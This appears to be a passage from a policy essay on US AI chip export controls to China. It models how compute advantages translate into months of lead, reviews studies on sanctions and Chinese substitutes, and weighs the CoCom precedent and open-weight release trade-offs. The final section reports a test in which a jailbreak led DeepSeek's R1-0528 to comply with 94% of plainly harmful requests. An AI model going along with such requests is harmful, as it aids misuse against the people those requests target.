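For *k*, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a study that expects America to have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens the controls. The ratio is now closer to five to one, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between individual labs can be much wider, and one estimate gives a leading American lab more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

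| American advantage (*k*) | Delay if *g* = 24 | Delay if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 10 | 8.7 months | 15.4 months |
| 36 | 13.5 months | 24 months |

The slower growth rate would apply if, for example, efficiency kept improving sixfold a year but labs could no longer add chips.

The faster rate fits the measured lags of four to eight months fairly well. At the present national ratio of five to one, the formula gives a lag of about six months. It fits DeepSeek less well, giving 13.5 months, while CAISI put the company's V4 model eight months behind. Distillation, published American research or good engineering could explain the difference.

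The formula also gives a rough price for a military-only rule. If a follower's computing power rises by a factor *r*, its delay shrinks by ln *r* ÷ ln *g*, whatever the delay was before. Under the present policy, Chinese companies might have about 3 million H100 equivalents after a year, if the November rule costs them most of what they rent. A military-only rule could add 1.4 to 2.7 million, about a million of them rented abroad, which would make their total 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. At the upper end:

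12 × ln 1.9 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 2.4 months

At the lower end, the answer is about a month and a half. With *g* = 6, the range is 2.6 to 4.3 months. If Beijing kept American chips out and Chinese labs regained only the million or so they rent, their total would rise from 3 million to 4 million, and the best Chinese models would arrive about one month sooner at the faster growth rate.

### Whether the delay can last

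Under this formula, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of about nine months for as long as the ratio holds, though it never becomes a permanent victory. Abiri notes that America has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and still leads by only months, and concludes that advantages in AI don't last. But a lead of only months is what the formula predicts, so its shortness doesn't show that it is temporary.

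The claim that controls can't stop China therefore depends on Chinese computing power growing about as fast as America's. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese labs had only Huawei's chips and American labs only Nvidia's, *k* would rise from 25 to 50 and the delay from about 12 months to 15. The delay would keep growing until Huawei's output grew as fast as Nvidia's. However, Chinese labs have other sources of chips, and these figures compare each year's output rather than all the chips in use.

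The assumption of equal methods may be the weakest part of the formula. Anthropic argues that labs find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips, so a lead in computing power produces a lead in methods too. The follower's effective compute would then grow more slowly, lengthening the delay. Distillation and published research shorten the delay by letting the follower copy methods it lacked the resources to discover. The formula also leaves out data, talent and the chips that labs set aside for customers.

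Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted against both chip evasion and distillation. The 11-fold advantage it cites would give only nine months at the faster growth rate and 16 at the slower one. A two-year lead at the faster rate would require a 576-fold advantage (24²). The chip advantage alone is therefore not enough to reach Anthropic's range. That would also require slower growth than in recent years, a large effect from stopping distillation, or a lead in methods that builds on itself, any of which could happen.

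### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

The closest precedent for a military-only rule also provides some of the best evidence on substitution. In June 2007, BIS began requiring licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. This was an early version of section 744.21, the military rule still in force.

BIS's 2006 draft list covered 77 categories of goods, and BIS dropped 18 of them after hearing objections. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had been importing goods in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

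The first group's imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the other firms', although the rule restricted only military uses. Many American exporters, especially small ones, couldn't work out whether their customers had ties to the military, so they avoided the risk of selling to them. A military-only rule for chips might therefore cut off some civilian buyers too. The effect would probably be much smaller for chips, because Nvidia can afford more lawyers than a small exporter and a big Chinese order would justify the work of checking the buyer.

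The affected firms also increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%, but from a very low base. Their annual rate rose by 0.07 applications per firm, from about one application for every 50 firms to one for every 11.

The rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely. Their records of who supplied whom begin in 2014, so a company that won customers by inventing a substitute after 2007 would look as if it had been a supplier all along. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology.

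*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese patenting in critical technologies goes together with other signs of progress, and that its quality has not declined relative to American patents. This makes it harder to dismiss the patents as paperwork with little invention behind them.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patent citations to trace how later American sanctions affected firms across linked fields. Firms in sanctioned fields did worse, as did "downstream" firms, whose technology builds on theirs. "Upstream" firms, which develop technology that the sanctioned fields use, became more productive and produced more high-quality inventions. Chinese firms in fields with weaker links to American technology took out more patents but earned less, which Han and colleagues called "reinventing the wheel" in a 2026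 summary.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found a similar pattern. Companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents after being placed on the Entity List, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. Upstream fields again showed a modest increase. But the decline came entirely from listed companies that had previously worked with American inventors, so it is weak evidence about the effect of losing access to chips.

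The financial damage was larger. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that a listing cut a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so most of these companies shrank without failing. Albertson and colleagues also list several studies in which listed firms became more innovative, contrary to the World Bank's result. The evidence for gains upstream is more consistent than the evidence on the listed companies.

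In a passage about how Chinese firms adapted, Abiri also cites CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of thirty semiconductor companies, as suggesting that the controls strengthened the companies they affected. But the study covers American and allied companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68% over two years, compared with 27% for the others. CSIS suggests that the boom in AI chips may explain the difference, since the affected companies were the ones selling them. The study is useful evidence against the fear that losing Chinese customers would leave American chipmakers short of research money, but it has no bearing on Chinese substitutes.

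For AI chips, the labs are in the position of the firms that lose an input, while Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese toolmakers are upstream. The studies therefore suggest that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. But the help appears too small to replace the chips that the controls keep out of China. Unrestricted civilian sales might bring China 0.9 to 2.2 million H100 equivalents a year, while estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 run from 390,000 to 880,000. Even if the controls were responsible for all of that output, it would not quite make up for the lost imports, and some of the credit belongs to Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency, which began before the controls.

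This comparison assumes that Beijing would allow the imports. If it wouldn't, the American controls deny Chinese labs much less, but they also help Huawei less, because Beijing's own restrictions would protect Huawei's market anyway.

The balance could shift as Chinese factories grow. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term but encourage it to pursue independence with more unity and urgency. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of a network of more than 2,000 companies making China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser thinks this might be achievable for older chips but isn't credible for the advanced chips that train AI.

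The prospect of Chinese companies replacing American chips with domestic ones is a better argument against imposing the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now. These companies have already built factories and hired engineers, and they would be foolish to close the factories in response to a US policy change that might last three months.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried to hold back a rival's technology before. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Most NATO members and Japan took part, meeting in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. They worked under a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, and disbanded the group in 1994.

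*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the present controls, collects historians' and officials' assessments of CoCom's effects. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The historian Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military technology to an important degree. The study itself gives more weight to the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing and spreading the foreign technology it obtained.

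The best-known failure came to light in 1987, when American intelligence analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. The propellers made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in violation of CoCom's rules.

A few smuggled shipments matter much less under chip controls than they did under CoCom's. A few milling machines can shape propellers for a whole fleet, whereas a leading AI lab needs tens of thousands of chips and has to keep buying newer ones. But chipmaking machines are a lot like the milling machines, since each can go on producing for years. That may be why Sanders considers restrictions on chipmaking equipment more important than anything else for preventing a competitive Chinese AI chip industry.

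Most other differences make the controls harder to sustain now. China is much better than the Soviet Union was at turning foreign technology into products. America's allies trade heavily with China and feel less threatened by it than they did by the Soviet Union. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members including Russia, targets no particular country, and lets each member decide what to export.

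*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds signs of the problem in trade data: American controls on semiconductor products reduced American chip exports, but exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. But the best AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than most Cold War technologies did, so Washington needs help from fewer governments to restrict the chips themselves.

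CoCom's members also wanted to restrict military technology and leave civilian trade alone, roughly as a military-only rule would, but American officials kept pressing for longer control lists. The Bucy Report of 1976, which shaped the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because using them increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. If American officials came to see Chinese chatbots in the same way, they might soon extend a military-only rule to civilian uses.

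### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Brookings' February 2026 commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* takes its framing from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who wrote that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off. If superintelligence is a few years away and requires the best chips, even a short delay could decide who gets it first. If it isn't, strict controls shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

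The Brookings commentary argues that AI progress has levelled off. It says that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", that the big models are becoming interchangeable commodities, and that future gains will come from useful applications. It adds that Chinese labs are doing well regardless, and that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

The Brookings commentary's reasoning is sound enough, but its premise is out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. The best American models improved quickly again in the autumn, and Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own research and development. This does not settle when superintelligence will arrive, but AI did not level off in 2026 and is now speeding up its own development. By the commentary's own reasoning,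 that is a reason to keep the controls.

Anthropic argues the opposite in a paper published in May. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and says that decisions made in 2026 will largely determine who leads. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure before anyone had fixed them. Anthropic also thinks that a close race would push labs on both sides to release models without proper testing, and that Beijing would be more willing to discuss safety with a country that was well ahead.

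The argument about infrastructure seems the strongest of these, because finding a flaw first is valuable even if the lead lasts only weeks. Anthropic's claim that a government can deploy a new military capability within weeks is more doubtful. If armed forces take years to test and certify a system, as Graylin suggests, a nine-month lead in the underlying model may disappear before anyone uses it. Chatham House adds that countries also compete over how quickly their economies adopt AI, and that in this competition a small model in wide use can be more valuable than the best one. Chip controls also affect adoption, however, because wide use takes a lot of chips.

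The safety argument depends on how American labs use their lead. They could spend the nine months testing more carefully or trying to extend the lead. Abiri thinks governments tend to do the latter, giving up safeguards for an advantage that rivals soon erase.

Faster AI research also shortens the delay that controls create. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year instead of 24-fold, a tenfold advantage would last six months instead of almost nine. The follower would be just as far behind in effective compute, so the leader's military or commercial edge would be about as large as before. But passing a law, negotiating a treaty or replacing a hospital's software would still take as many months as it does now. The acceleration that makes Anthropic's warning more urgent therefore also reduces the time that controls give institutions to prepare.

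### Who has to wait for an open model

When a chip shortage delays a Chinese open-weight model, everyone who would have downloaded it has to wait. Some of them would have misused it. Anthropic cites a CAISI test that used a well-known jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then went along with 94% of the plainly harmful requests, while American models did so for only 8%. Other users would have used the model to find and fix security flaws in their own systems.

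*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off for a lab that has built something useful for both attack and defence. The lab can control access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost none. If it withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes by stealing, distilling or waiting for someone else's release. Each group succeeds at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for attackers, a wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, a wait of about 1.43 years.

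Publishing helps a group only if it would not have found a substitute by then. If the model is worth *q* to a group, the expected gain after *t* years is:

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

With Commey's values for *q*, 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, the gains after one year are 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Publishing would then help defenders slightly more, because they were less likely to have found another route.

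That doesn't mean a lab should publish, because publishing also equips casual attackers who had no other way to get the capability, and nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version of the model, publishing is better than control once sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than a threshold rate. But that threshold may not exist, because control is better at any speed if casual misuse is bad enough, and publishing is better at any speed if the benefits of access are large enough.

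Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, control in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. When he widened the ranges of the assumptions, control's share rose to 32.3%. Commey chose the input values for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. They mainly show how much the best policy depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

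The model is about a lab's decision to publish and leaves out chip exports, but it can be extended to them. Commey treats foreign releases as one of the routes to a substitute, and the rates for different routes add up. Suppose Chinese open models contribute 0.5 to each group's rate, and a chip shortage cuts this to 0.4:

Attackers: 1 ÷ 0.85 − 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.12 years, or 1.5 months

Defenders: 1 ÷ 0.60 − 1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.24 years, or 2.9 months

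The same shortage delays the defenders almost twice as long because they have fewer alternatives. A delay to the next Kimi model may barely affect a state that has its own hackers and spies.

However, some defenders already have access to the best closed models, and for them a delay in Chinese open models is useful. It resembles the head start in Commey's model, in which the defenders have to deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and have a window of τ years, their chance of success is:

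μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate, and Commey sets μ at 2.5. With a window of 8.7 months, the delay for a tenfold advantage in computing power, the chance is 67%. If a military-only rule shortened the window by 2.4 months, the chance would fall to 61%. These figures are rough because they count Chinese releases twice, since the attackers' rate already includes them. A drop of six percentage points is small for any one flaw, but it would apply to every flaw that the new models can find.

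Developers who had Mythos early, such as Firefox's, benefit from a longer window. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and can't get or afford the best closed model has to wait for the next good open one. That model could also come from Nvidia, Meta or Mistral, whose chip supply doesn't depend on what BIS lets China buy.
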